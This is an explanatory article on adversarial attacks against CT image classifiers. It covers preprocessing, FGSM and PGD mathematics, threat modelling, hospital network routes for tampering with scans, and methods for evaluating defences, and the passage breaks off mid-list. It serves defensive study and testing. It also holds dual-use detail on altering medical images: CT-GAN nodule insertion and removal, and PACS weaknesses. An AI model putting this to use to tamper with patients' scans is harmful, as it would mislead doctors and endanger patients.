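# Defending medical CT classifiers against adversarial attacks with adversarial training and attention modules

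## How CT classifiers work and how gradient attacks fool them

Computed tomography (CT) produces cross-sectional images of the body. A scanner measures from many angles how strongly tissue weakens an X-ray beam, and a computer turns the measurements into slices. Neural networks can classify slices or whole scans, for example as bleeding or no bleeding, benign or malignant nodule, or liver or kidney. An attacker who can work out how a network responds to each pixel can alter a scan so that the network misclassifies it, often with changes too small for a radiologist to notice. The altered scan is called an adversarial example.

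Researchers have tried many defenses against adversarial attacks. Adversarial training trains the network on adversarial examples made against it. Attention modules are added parts of the network that strengthen some image features and weaken others. Judging either one requires knowing what the network receives, what it computes, and how an attacker exploits that computation.

### From scan to model input

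A CT image records density in Hounsfield units (HU), a linear scale on which water is 0 and air is about −1,000. Lung tissue measures about −700 to −600, liver about 60, and dense bone from 500 to 1,900. Clinical scanners commonly store 4,096 levels, from −1,024 to 3,071. Many networks, however, use an input format designed for ordinary photographs, which have 256 levels per colour.

So software first chooses a window, the range of HU that it will spread over the available greys. A window is defined by its level, which is the centre of the range, and its width. Radiopaedia's *windowing ct* lists width 80 and level 40 as typical for the brain, so everything below 0 HU turns black and everything above 80 HU turns white. For the lungs it lists width 1,500 and level −600.

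*Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers* (Kline, Kitamura and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample description of all the preprocessing steps. The software applies a window of level 50 and width 100, converts the values to whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rescales these to the range 0 to 1. Grey matter at 40 HU becomes 0.40 and clotted blood at 65 HU becomes 0.65. The software then standardises the values with the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, pads the slice to a square and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels.

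A CT scan contains many slices, and models differ in how much of that depth they take as input. The nodule detectors in *Inter-Slice Representation Outweighs Bounding-Box Supervision Extent in Lightweight 2.5D Pulmonary Nodule Detection* use a network designed for photographs and fill its three colour channels with either three copies of one slice or three neighbouring slices. The lung nodule classifier in *Combined model integrating deep learning, radiomics, and clinical data* takes small cubes, 32 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) on a side, with intensities from −1,024 to 400 HU rescaled to 0 to 1. The COVID-19 classifier in *Explained Deep Learning Framework for COVID-19 Detection in Volumetric CT Images* takes a stack of slices, each shrunk from 512 × 512 to 128 × 128 pixels to save memory.

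A common shortcut is to rescale each CT slice separately. *BCIW-Net*, a system for outlining liver tumours, does this by setting each slice's darkest pixel to 0 and its brightest to 1. A given grey level then has no fixed value in HU, so the same pixel change can mean a different physical change in the next slice.

### What the classifier computes

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products, which gives a map of where some pattern occurs: an edge, say, or a patch of texture. A simple non-linear function follows, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Later layers apply filters to the maps of earlier ones, and pooling layers shrink the maps along the way. At the end the network combines what is left into one score per class, z₁, z₂ and so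 on. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The loss measures how badly the probabilities fit the correct label y. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which for one image is L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.05 when p_y is 0.95 and about 3 when p_y is 0.05.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. In training, each weight has a slope, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training procedure moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with more images. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes these slopes, can just as easily hold the weights fixed and compute one slope per pixel, and a gradient attack needs only these pixel slopes.

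### Adversarial examples, norms and access

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of an adversarial example. Adding a perturbation δ to an image x with correct label y produces a new image, x′ = x + δ. The new image is an adversarial example if the network assigns it a class other than y and the distance between x and x′ stays within a limit ε, the perturbation budget.

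The distance needs a norm, and two are in common use:

L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, the largest change to any one pixel

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), the square root of the summed squared changes

L∞ and L2 budgets permit quite different attacks. If an attacker changes every pixel of a 224 × 224 image by four grey levels out of 255, the change has an L∞ size of 4/255, or about 0.016, and an L2 size of about 3.5. An L2 budget of 3.5 would also allow the attacker to turn twelve pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged, which an L∞ budget of 4/255 forbids.

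A small perturbation budget is also meant to keep the correct diagnosis unchanged. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) distinguishes adversarial attacks, which aim to preserve whether an image shows disease, from manipulations that alter the image's content. If a forger adds a tumour to a scan, a network that reports a tumour has classified the image correctly.

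Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and computes the gradient on it directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on a different model for the same task, then submits it to the target. This often works because networks with different designs and training data tend to misread the same altered images, but it usually works less well than a white-box attack. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked a network that read handwritten digits. The network misread 89.4% of the adversarial examples computed on an undefended network of its own kind, and 40.9% of those computed on a second, adversarially trained network.

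### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and ∇ₓL for the list of pixel slopes. The attacker runs the scan through the network, computes the loss against the correct label, and backpropagates to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. The attack then brightens each pixel with a positive slope by the full budget, ε, and darkens each pixel with a negative slope by the same amount. A final clip keeps all values between 0 and 1. The attack can ignore slope sizes because an L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so changing one pixel less doesn't allow the attacker to change another more.

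Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for work on defences. With a random start it reads:

x⁰ = x + u, with each uᵢ drawn at random between −ε and ε

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. For the L∞ norm, this just means clipping each pixel to its permitted range. (The method is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up.) For example, if a pixel starts at 120 grey levels, with a budget of 4 and a step of 1, it may end anywhere from 116 to 124. Suppose the random start puts it at 122.6. The slope is positive, so the first step takes it to 123.6 and the second to 124.6,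 which the projection clips to 124. If the slope at the new image is negative, the third step takes the pixel down to 123.

PGD improves on FGSM by computing a new gradient at the current image at every step. Because its starting point is random, the attacker can also run it repeatedly and keep the most damaging result. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at points far apart but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attacker using gradients alone would do much better. They used handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so the conjecture has been tested less on images the size of a CT slice.

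### How tiny changes add up

A linear score shows why changes this small can matter. Let the score be s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, one weight per pixel over a 224 × 224 image, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. There are 50,176 pixels. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 4/255 lowers each pixel that has a positive weight by 4/255 and raises each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every pixel now pushes the score down by 0.01 × 4/255, about 0.00016, and the total is

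50,176 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 7.9

Suppose a positive score means disease, and a logistic function converts the score into a probability. A scan with a score of 4 has a 98% probability of disease before the attack and 2% after it. Random noise of the same size barely changes the score because the effects of different pixels mostly cancel. With a random sign at each pixel, the score typically moves by about 0.035, less than a two-hundredth as far as under the attack. A network that remains accurate under scanner noise may therefore have no resistance to an attack.

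Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in a linear model with n pixels and an average weight size m, changing each pixel by ε can move the score by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though the L∞ size of the change stays the same. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave in much the same linear way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this explanation from networks whose output is made of many linear pieces. If the explanation held, an image and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece. They lay on different ones, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The formula therefore explains why having many pixels helps an attacker, but a single gradient is a poor guide to how the score changes farther from the image, so PGD benefits from recomputing it at each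 step.

A different explanation starts from the data. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tested it on five sets of small medical images, one of them CT slices labelled by organ. They trained a network, used PGD with a budget of 4/255 to push each training image it classified correctly into a randomly chosen wrong class, and relabelled the image with that class. To a specialist, the new training set would look like ordinary images with senseless labels. A new network trained only on this set still beat chance on unaltered, correctly labelled test images in all five sets. On pneumonia X-rays, it reached 81.62% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

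The patterns that PGD inserted must therefore carry real information about the classes, even though people cannot see them. Ordinary training favors such patterns because they raise a network's accuracy, but an attacker can easily flip them. At the same budget, AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, reduced the accuracy of every undefended network, including the CT one, to almost zero.

### Are medical classifiers easier to fool?

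Many papers repeat the claim that medical classifiers are more fragile than photograph classifiers, usually citing *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019). Ma, Niu and colleagues adapted ResNet-50, a 50-layer network first trained on photographs, to retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images, then attacked it. At a budget of 1/255, PGD cut accuracy from 91% to zero on the retinal images, from 94% to zero on the X-rays, and from 88% to 0.4% on the skin images. Under FGSM, accuracy on the skin images was 30%, which shows how much PGD's extra steps can matter.

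Ma and colleagues gave two reasons why medical images are more vulnerable to attack than photographs. Some medical images have rich texture over wide areas, which makes the network sensitive to many regions unrelated to the disease. But they mainly blamed the use of networks designed to distinguish a thousand kinds of object for simple two-class tasks. They argued that a network too large for its task has a sharp loss surface. When they plotted the loss for pixel changes of up to 8/255, it rose steeply near medical images and stayed fairly flat near photographs.

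The study included no CT images, and the comparison with photographs is shaky. The figure for photographs, a budget above 8/255, came from another paper's targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong class. That is harder than producing any wrong class, which was enough for the medical attacks. The networks also received pixels scaled from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1, so a budget of 1/255 on that scale would be only half a grey level. The study never varied network size.

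Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, did vary it. They trained a plain five-layer network and four ResNets of 8 to 50 layers on chest X-rays, skin images and optical coherence tomography (OCT), which scans the retina with light and is unrelated to CT. All five networks scored between 95% and 98% on unaltered images. Under PGD they came apart, as these accuracies show (budgets apparently in grey levels out of 255):

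| Network | Chest X-ray, ε = 1 | Skin, ε = 0.1 | Retinal OCT, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 88.4% | 92.6% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 15.1% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 7.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.4% | 41.8% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 43.6% | 36.1% |

Rodriguez and colleagues advise hospitals that cannot defend against attacks to pick the smallest model that performs adequately. The table only partly supports this advice. It uses the budgets at which the gap between the best and worst models was widest, and there is no steady trend from ResNet-20 upwards. The best model also differs from the others in design. It has the fewest layers of the five, but its large filters bring it to roughly 8.5 million weights, so it may not be the smallest.

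Adversarial training makes the effect of network size even less clear. When the same team adversarially trained the four ResNets, ResNet-8 resisted attacks best on X-rays and skin images, but ResNet-50 did better on OCT, scoring 68% to ResNet-8's 47%. Mądry and colleagues had found that a network needs more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images, because it has to learn a more complicated boundary.

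Model size alone is a poor guide to how robust a CT classifier will be, and results on photographs are also inconclusive. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that larger models tend to be more robust within one family of designs, but finds little correlation across families. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) estimates from a fitted line that attack success falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. However, that estimate averages over random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, so it is weak evidence about robustness to PGD.

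*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) provides a better-controlled comparison. Konz and Mazurowski trained the same six networks on seven radiology data sets, including one of brain CT for haemorrhage, and on four sets of ordinary images. They used equal numbers of training images and attacked all the models with FGSM at the same budgets. The radiology models were typically more vulnerable. The proposed explanation is that a small bleed or tumour changes the label but leaves most of the image unchanged, so images with different labels can be very similar. Konz and Mazurowski call this label sharpness. To estimate it, they divide the difference in label by the distance between the images for each pair, then take the largest result. It was around 2.5 times as high for the radiology sets.

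If two classes lie close together, any boundary between them must pass close to some images, whatever the network's size. The correlation between label sharpness and damage from the attack was moderate, ranging from 0.37 to 0.70 across the six networks at 2/255, and it fell to 0.18 for one network at 8/255. FGSM is also the weaker of the two attacks. Eleven data sets, only one of them CT, are too few to predict how a particular CT task will behave.

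## Deciding which changes to a scan to defend against

Some changes to a scan, such as a forged tumour, also change the correct answer, so a classifier should not resist every change. Before choosing a defence, a developer has to decide which changes the classifier must withstand. Security engineers call the written decision a threat model, which sets out who might alter a scan and why, where they could do it, what they know about the classifier, and how large a change they may make.

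### Who would want a wrong answer

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of motives for attacking medical classifiers. One example comes from American medical billing, where providers already choose billing codes with the claims-approval software in mind. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a classifier labels it malignant. Fraudsters might first submit photographs of other people's moles. If the insurer began checking whose mole it was, the fraudsters could instead make imperceptible changes to the right patient's photograph. In a drug trial, a company could similarly add adversarial noise to the images taken after treatment so that an algorithm measures an improvement. Neither example involves CT, but the second could easily apply to it because cancer trials often measure tumours on CT scans.

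An altered image can be harder to detect than a swapped one. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that many medical images are about as individual as fingerprints, so software could detect a substitute by comparing it with the patient's earlier images. A slightly altered image of the right patient would pass this check. Specialists also disagree about borderline cases, so a fraudster who altered only those would be hard to catch even on expert review.

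In these examples, the person who alters the image is also entitled to submit it, so they don't need to break into a system. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, suggests asking whether the people sending data to a model have different incentives from the people running it. Often they don't; for example, a radiology department that runs a bleeding detector on its own scans gains nothing by fooling it. Finlayson found no insurer or regulator that used computer vision for approvals, and therefore called attacks on imaging systems hypothetical. Finlayson also thought it unlikely that people would hack diagnoses to hurt patients. Researchers may have a motive, however, and *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning* considers scientists who alter data to make a model's results look better.

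No one has publicly documented a gradient attack on a CT classifier in clinical use. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care. More recently Po-Hao Chen, chair of the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, said there are no published data on successful cyberattacks against hospital radiology departments specifically, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026). Chen still believes that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence of safety, because a gradient attack leaves a scan that looks normal and a hospital would probably need an untouched copy to discover it.

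### Where someone could alter a scan

A CT scanner's workstation sends finished slices to the hospital's image archive, called a PACS (picture archiving and communication system). The slices travel as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images. Radiologists' workstations fetch them from the archive. Diagnostic software may also fetch them, and Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* lists it among the downstream systems. Some hospitals also send scans to a cloud service.

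Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, showed how exposed a hospital's network can be. With the hospital's permission, they waited at night for cleaners to open the doors and connected a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, between a CT scanner's workstation and the archive. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could control it by Wi-Fi from a waiting room about 20 metres away. They scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images, which the scanner sent twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that was supposed to encrypt them but didn't. Within ten minutes they had also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff. Some hospital networks may still be exposed. SC Media's *Hospital security compromised by social engineering and poor network practices* (2026) describes a security tester who found MRI machines on the same network as guest Wi-Fi.

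Archives and viewers have weaknesses too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recalled IntelePACS, an archive system, over a flaw that would let attackers take over administrator sessions and modify or delete study data (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*). A GE image viewer could expose login details on the workstation, which might allow an outsider to manipulate data (Radiology Business, *'Cybersecurity vulnerability' spurs FDA recall of GE HealthCare image viewers*). Older versions of Orthanc, a free DICOM server, did not require a password by default when remote access was on (SecurityWeek). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has also warned of default credentials in its advisory *Philips Vue PACS (Update A)* and of unencrypted transmission in its advisory *Santesoft Sante PACS Server*.

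The route also has weaknesses at both ends. GE HealthCare recalled some of its Revolution Apex CT scanners over a cybersecurity vulnerability in 2026, according to DOTmed. Siggi Petursson of the security company Varist told Digital Health Insights that, at the other end, an attacker can modify a scan on the computer that first receives it, before it goes to the cloud. He was describing how malware could be hidden in the file, but the same access would let someone change the pixels.

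These weaknesses make tampering possible, but they are not evidence that anyone has done it. An intruder who can write to an archive could also do something simpler, such as delete a scan or swap two patients' files. A gradient attack is worth the trouble only if the scan must still look right to a person and the classifier's answer matters by itself. That could happen where software decides which scans a radiologist reads first, or where nobody reads the scan. If a radiologist reads every scan carefully and ignores the software, a gradient attack achieves little.

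### What the attacker knows

Developers of medical classifiers make attacks easier by building on the same few networks. In 2018 Finlayson and colleagues observed that nearly all of the most successful published methods adapted one of a small set of networks first trained on photographs. An attacker can train a similar network and use it for a transfer attack. Researchers also tend to publish their designs and sometimes their weights.

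It is safer to assume a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights, and who also knows how the defence works. A developer can't easily check that the weights have stayed secret, and a leak is hard to fix. Replacing a leaked model means training and validating a new one, and Finlayson and colleagues note that medical software is notoriously difficult to update. A classifier that truly withstands this attacker also withstands one who knows less and has the same budget.

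### Changes that a pixel budget leaves out

Mirsky and colleagues changed the anatomy in scans rather than using a classifier's gradient to alter them. Their software, CT-GAN, uses generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. To add a tumour, the software chooses a place in the lung and cuts out a cube of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels around it. It blanks the central 16 × 16 × 16 voxels, and a generator fills the gap to match the surrounding tissue. The software then adds noise to hide the blur left by rescaling and pastes the cube back.

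The generator's training data determines what it puts in the gap. Mirsky and colleagues trained one generator on nodules 10 to 16 mm across, so it inserts a large nodule. They trained another on benign nodules less than 3 mm across, so it replaces a large nodule with harmless-looking tissue.

Three radiologists then read 70 tampered scans mixed with 30 authentic ones. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had nodules inserted, and declared 94% of patients healthy when nodules had been removed from their scans. After learning of the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with inserted nodules and 87% of those with removed nodules. A lung cancer screening model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been tampered with.

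The screening model that Mirsky and colleagues tested read the altered pictures correctly, although they count its errors as a successful adversarial attack. A more robust classifier would do no better, because the evidence it needs is no longer in the scan. The defence against forgery is to verify that the file hasn't changed since the scanner produced it, for instance with a digital signature.

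The motives also differ. Mirsky and colleagues imagine someone who fakes a car accident, adds a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan and claims on a disability policy. They also imagine a blackmailer who alters a few scans and demands money from the hospital to reveal which ones. Both schemes depend on deceiving doctors, which a gradient attack is designed not to do.

Finlayson expected that many people who would never submit a fake image might still rotate or rescale a real one, or choose the most favourable of several. With CT, a hospital could pick whichever reconstruction of the same scan gave the answer it wanted. Even a small rotation can change pixels at the edge of a bone by hundreds of HU, so a classifier trained to resist small pixel changes may have no protection against rotation. A developer who wants to defend against these manipulations has to list them separately from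 small pixel changes.

### The budget in Hounsfield units

For small pixel changes, the developer must still set ε. Papers usually state it as a fraction of the grey scale, such as 4/255, which has no fixed physical meaning in CT. To convert it, multiply ε by the width of the window:

change in HU = ε × window width

This assumes that the software maps the window to the range 0 to 1.

| Values given to the network | Width | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
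|---|---|---|---|
| Brain window | 80 HU | 1.3 HU | 2.5 HU |
| A 400 HU window | 400 HU | 6.3 HU | 12.5 HU |
| Lung window | 1,500 HU | 23.5 HU | 47.1 HU |
| All 4,096 stored levels | 4,095 HU | 64.2 HU | 128.5 HU |

A developer can judge these figures by comparing them with noise, the random variation that a scanner produces even in uniform tissue. Noise depends on the dose, slice thickness and reconstruction method, so a developer should measure it on the scans that the classifier will read. A simple measure is the standard deviation of the HU values in a uniform area, such as the blood in the aorta. On a routine body scan, this is typically about 10 to 20 HU. If it is 15 HU, noise changes about one pixel in nine by more than 24 HU, which is the attacker's limit at ε = 4/255 in the lung window. In a 400 HU window, the same ε allows a change of only 6 HU, well below the noise.

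A change smaller than the noise is hard to see, but as the linear score showed, it can still reverse a diagnosis. The change and the noise should be measured at the same stage of processing, because shrinking a slice from 512 × 512 to 224 × 224 pixels usually averages neighbouring pixels, which lowers the noise.

Whether a person notices the change also depends on the window. A change of 24 HU covers four grey levels in the lung window, 15 in a 400 HU window and 75 in a brain window. An attack that is invisible in the image given to the network may therefore be obvious when a radiologist opens the same altered file in a narrower window.

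A budget can also be too large to preserve the diagnosis. Grey matter and clotted blood differ by only about 25 HU. If a network receives all 4,096 levels, a budget of 8/255 allows changes five times that large. An attacker could then add or erase a bleed in the image, and the network would be right to change its answer.

The conversion goes wrong if the paper scales pixels differently. On the scale from −1 to 1 that Ma and colleagues used, an ε of 4/255 is only 12 HU in the lung window. Other code applies the attack after standardising the image with ImageNet's statistics, where the standard deviation is roughly 0.225, so the same ε is about 5 HU. Rescaling each slice separately is worse, because the same ε then allows a different change in each slice. It is 22 HU in a slice whose values run from −1,000 to 400 HU, but 63 HU in a slice that contains a metal implant and runs from −1,000 to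 3,000 HU. To compare two papers' budgets, a reader needs to know the window, the numerical scale and the point at which the attack is applied.

### Why the norm matters as much as ε

An ε of 4/255 permits much larger changes under the L∞ norm than under the L2 norm. In a 224 × 224 image, the L∞ budget lets every pixel change by 4/255, which gives an L2 size of about 3.5. This is 224 times the L2 budget, because 224 is the square root of the number of pixels.

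The effect on a classifier can differ by just as much. An L∞ attack at 4/255 moved the earlier linear score by about 7.9, enough to reverse a confident diagnosis. With the same weights of ±0.01, the furthest an L2 attack at 4/255 can move it is

ε × √(Σᵢ wᵢ²) = 4/255 × 2.24 ≈ 0.035

Random noise of four grey levels typically causes at least that much. To cause even that much under the L2 budget, the attacker must spread the change evenly, at about 0.018 grey levels per pixel. This is a tenth of an HU in the lung window, so rounding to whole HU would erase it. A classifier may therefore keep its accuracy under an L2 attack at 4/255 only because the attack is too weak to test it.

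The gap grows with the size of the input, from a factor of 181 for a cube of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels to about 12,500 for a full scan of 512 × 512 × 600. This makes L2 budgets hard to compare between networks that take inputs of different sizes. One lung-cancer study of attention with adversarial training, discussed later, uses an L2 attack.

The L2 norm does not separate small perturbations from forged tumours. If a slice 350 mm across fills a 224 × 224 image, a nodule 10 mm wide covers about 32 pixels. Raising those pixels from −650 to 40 HU in the lung window gives a change with an L2 norm of about 2.6. That is less than the 3.5 of an L∞ attack that changes every pixel by its full budget of 4/255. In the L∞ norm, however, the forged nodule is a change of 690 HU, almost thirty times that budget. L∞ is therefore the better choice if the developer wants a budget that rules out forged nodules but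 allows faint changes everywhere.

### Raw data, stored file or windowed image

The developer must also decide at which stage to assume the attacker changes the data. The earliest point at which an attacker can do this is in the raw projection data, the X-ray measurements from which a computer reconstructs the slices.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery* (2023), Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues attacked simulated measurements of this kind, made from chest scans. They assumed full knowledge of the reconstruction method and set L∞ budgets of 1%, 2.5% and 5% of the range of the measurements. The window formula can't convert these percentages to HU, because a change to one measurement affects many pixels in the reconstructed image. In one experiment, they used PGD to search for a change to the measurements that would alter how a classifier classified a single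 nodule after reconstruction, while a mask kept the rest of the slice almost the same. The attack nearly always succeeded, whether the reconstruction used a neural network or an older mathematical method.

Gandikota and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier to guide this attack because an attack guided by an ordinary classifier would have changed the answer without visibly changing the nodule. Their attack did visibly change the nodules, yet the altered slices still fitted the original measurements well. It exploited the doubt that low-dose measurements leave about what is in the body. The attack is therefore partly a forgery, and a robust classifier alone would not stop it.

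Few attackers could reach a scanner's raw measurements, but the scanner's own noise arises there. A developer who cares mainly about changes that a scanner could physically produce can simulate them in those measurements. *Learned denoising with simulated and experimental low-dose CT data* explains that many studies add Poisson noise, which describes the random counting of X-ray photons, and sometimes Gaussian noise as well. *Image Recovery from Synthetic Noise Artifacts in CT Scans Using Modified U-Net* used chest scans with enough noise added to the measurements before reconstruction to imitate a tenth of the normal dose. Photon noise varies with the inverse square root of the dose, so it should roughly triple at that level, for example from 15 HU to about 47 HU.

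Adding independent Gaussian noise to the pixels of a reconstructed scan is a poor way to simulate low-dose noise, because reconstruction spreads each measurement error along lines through the image. *PIMA-CT* reports that real low-dose noise has a different distribution from Gaussian noise. Even training on realistic noise can prepare a classifier for low-dose scans without making it resist PGD attacks.

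An attacker who alters the stored CT file can usually change a pixel only in steps of 1 HU, because these files usually hold whole HU values. In a brain window 80 HU wide, one grey level is 0.31 HU, so a budget of 3/255 or less is too small to change any single stored pixel. Shrinking the image can allow smaller changes, because raising two of four averaged pixels by 1 HU raises their average by 0.5 HU. Changing pixels far outside the window doesn't help the attacker either. The lung window runs from −1,350 to 150 HU, so bone at 800 HU stays white even if the attacker adds 24 HU to it.

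Most experiments alter the windowed image just before it enters the network. This is convenient, but in a hospital the attacker would have to break into the diagnostic software to do it. It can also allow changes that no altered file could produce. For example, if the network receives three copies of one slice, the attack may change each copy differently, even though the file contains only one slice. A fairer test changes the slice once and then runs the normal preprocessing. Gradients can pass back through windowing and resizing, so the attacker can still use PGD and round the result to whole HU at the end.

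A full volume gives the attacker more voxels to alter, but the attack may also take more work. If the software reports bleeding whenever any slice looks positive, an attacker can cause a false alarm by altering just one slice, but to hide a bleed they must fool the classifier on every slice that shows it. Accuracy on single attacked slices therefore doesn't translate directly into accuracy on patients whose scans were attacked, and the threat model should specify which of the two matters.

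### A sample statement

Here is a statement for an imaginary classifier that looks for suspicious lung nodules in a drug trial:

> The classifier reads chest CT slices through a window of width 1,500 HU and level −600 HU, scaled from 0 to 1 and resized to 224 × 224 pixels. It receives three copies of each slice and reports a patient as positive if any slice is positive. The attacker works at a hospital taking part in the trial and wants to change a patient's result in either direction. They can alter the stored DICOM files after reconstruction and before upload, they have the classifier's weights and preprocessing code, and they know how we have defended it. They may change any pixel in any slice by a whole number of HU, up to 23, which is an L∞ budget of 4/255 of the window, rounded down. The three copies of a slice must stay identical. The attack succeeds if it changes a patient's result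 from correct to incorrect. We will also report results for 11 HU and 47 HU. We do not expect the classifier to resist inserted or removed nodules, exchanged scans, rotated images, a favourable choice of reconstruction, or changes to the raw projection data, so other safeguards must deal with these. We will test separately whether the classifier tolerates realistic low-dose noise.

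## How to test whether a defence works

A written threat model determines which attacks a developer should run. The developer should also settle the rest of the test before training anything, including which patients it uses and which models it compares. Otherwise the developer can easily keep adjusting the defence or the attack until the results look good. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly show most proposed defences to be ineffective. They advise anyone who has built a defence to try as hard as possible to break it.

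### Splitting the data by patient

Neighbouring CT slices look almost the same. If software shuffles all the slices and puts 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set, a test slice from the middle of a scan has a 1 − 0.2² = 96% chance of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set. The network can then score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. This mistake, called patient leakage, inflates clean accuracy. It probably inflates robust accuracy too, because networks tend to resist attacks better on images they trained on.

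The remedy is a patient-level split, which puts every slice of every scan from one patient into the same set. The developer should split the data before making rotated or flipped copies and look for duplicates when combining public collections, since the same patient may appear in more than one.

Patients who are not in the training set should form two groups. The developer uses the first, the validation set, to choose settings, decide when to stop training and pick the score above which a slice counts as positive. The test set stays untouched until all these choices are final. If a developer had 20 equally good versions of a model and kept the one that did best on 497 test slices, luck alone could add nearly three points to an accuracy of 86%. (This assumes that the versions make independent errors. Real ones share many errors, so they would gain less.)

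### Choosing the models to compare

Every defended model needs an undefended one for comparison, with the same design, data, preprocessing and length of training. The undefended model shows how much the defence lowers clean accuracy and whether the attack works. In the study by Mouton and colleagues, AutoAttack reduced an undefended CT network's accuracy almost to zero at a budget of 4/255. If an attack at a similar budget leaves an undefended model at 60% accuracy, the developer should suspect that the attack is faulty.

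Testing a defence that combines an attention module with adversarial training requires four models, because the network with the module and the network without it must each be trained both ordinarily and adversarially. The difference in performance between the two adversarially trained models shows what the module adds. Comparing only the full combination with a plain network doesn't separate the effect of the module from that of adversarial training.

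Results also vary by chance, because training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order. Each of the four models therefore needs several training runs with different random seeds, preferably five, and the paper should report the spread of the results as well as the average.

### Running PGD properly

The first serious attack to run is white-box PGD against the whole system, including windowing and resizing. FGSM is a useful check, but Carlini and colleagues say it should never be the only attack.

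Running PGD for too few steps can make a defence look stronger than it is. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, tested a network built from simulated oscillators on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. At a budget of 8/255, the network's accuracy was 79.8% after 10 steps of PGD and 76.1% after 100. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that accuracy doesn't fall further. They also recommend at least ten random starting points. On photographs at a budget of 8/255, white-box attacks generally stop improving within 1,000 steps, and sometimes within 100.

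An image should count towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack and every restart. Suppose two attacks each cause a model to misclassify 30 of 100 images. If they are the same 30 images, robust accuracy is 70%, but if the two groups don't overlap, it is 40%. A table that lists each attack separately would show 70% in both cases.

The developer should also plot accuracy against the perturbation budget, going well beyond the budget in the threat model. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey. A network classifies identical images the same way, so its accuracy at that budget can't exceed the share of images in the most common class. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack has missed changes that would lower it.

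### AutoAttack

PGD works badly if the user picks a poor step size or loss, and a bad attack makes any defence look good. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that increases the cross-entropy loss and adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled, and then resumes from the best image so far.
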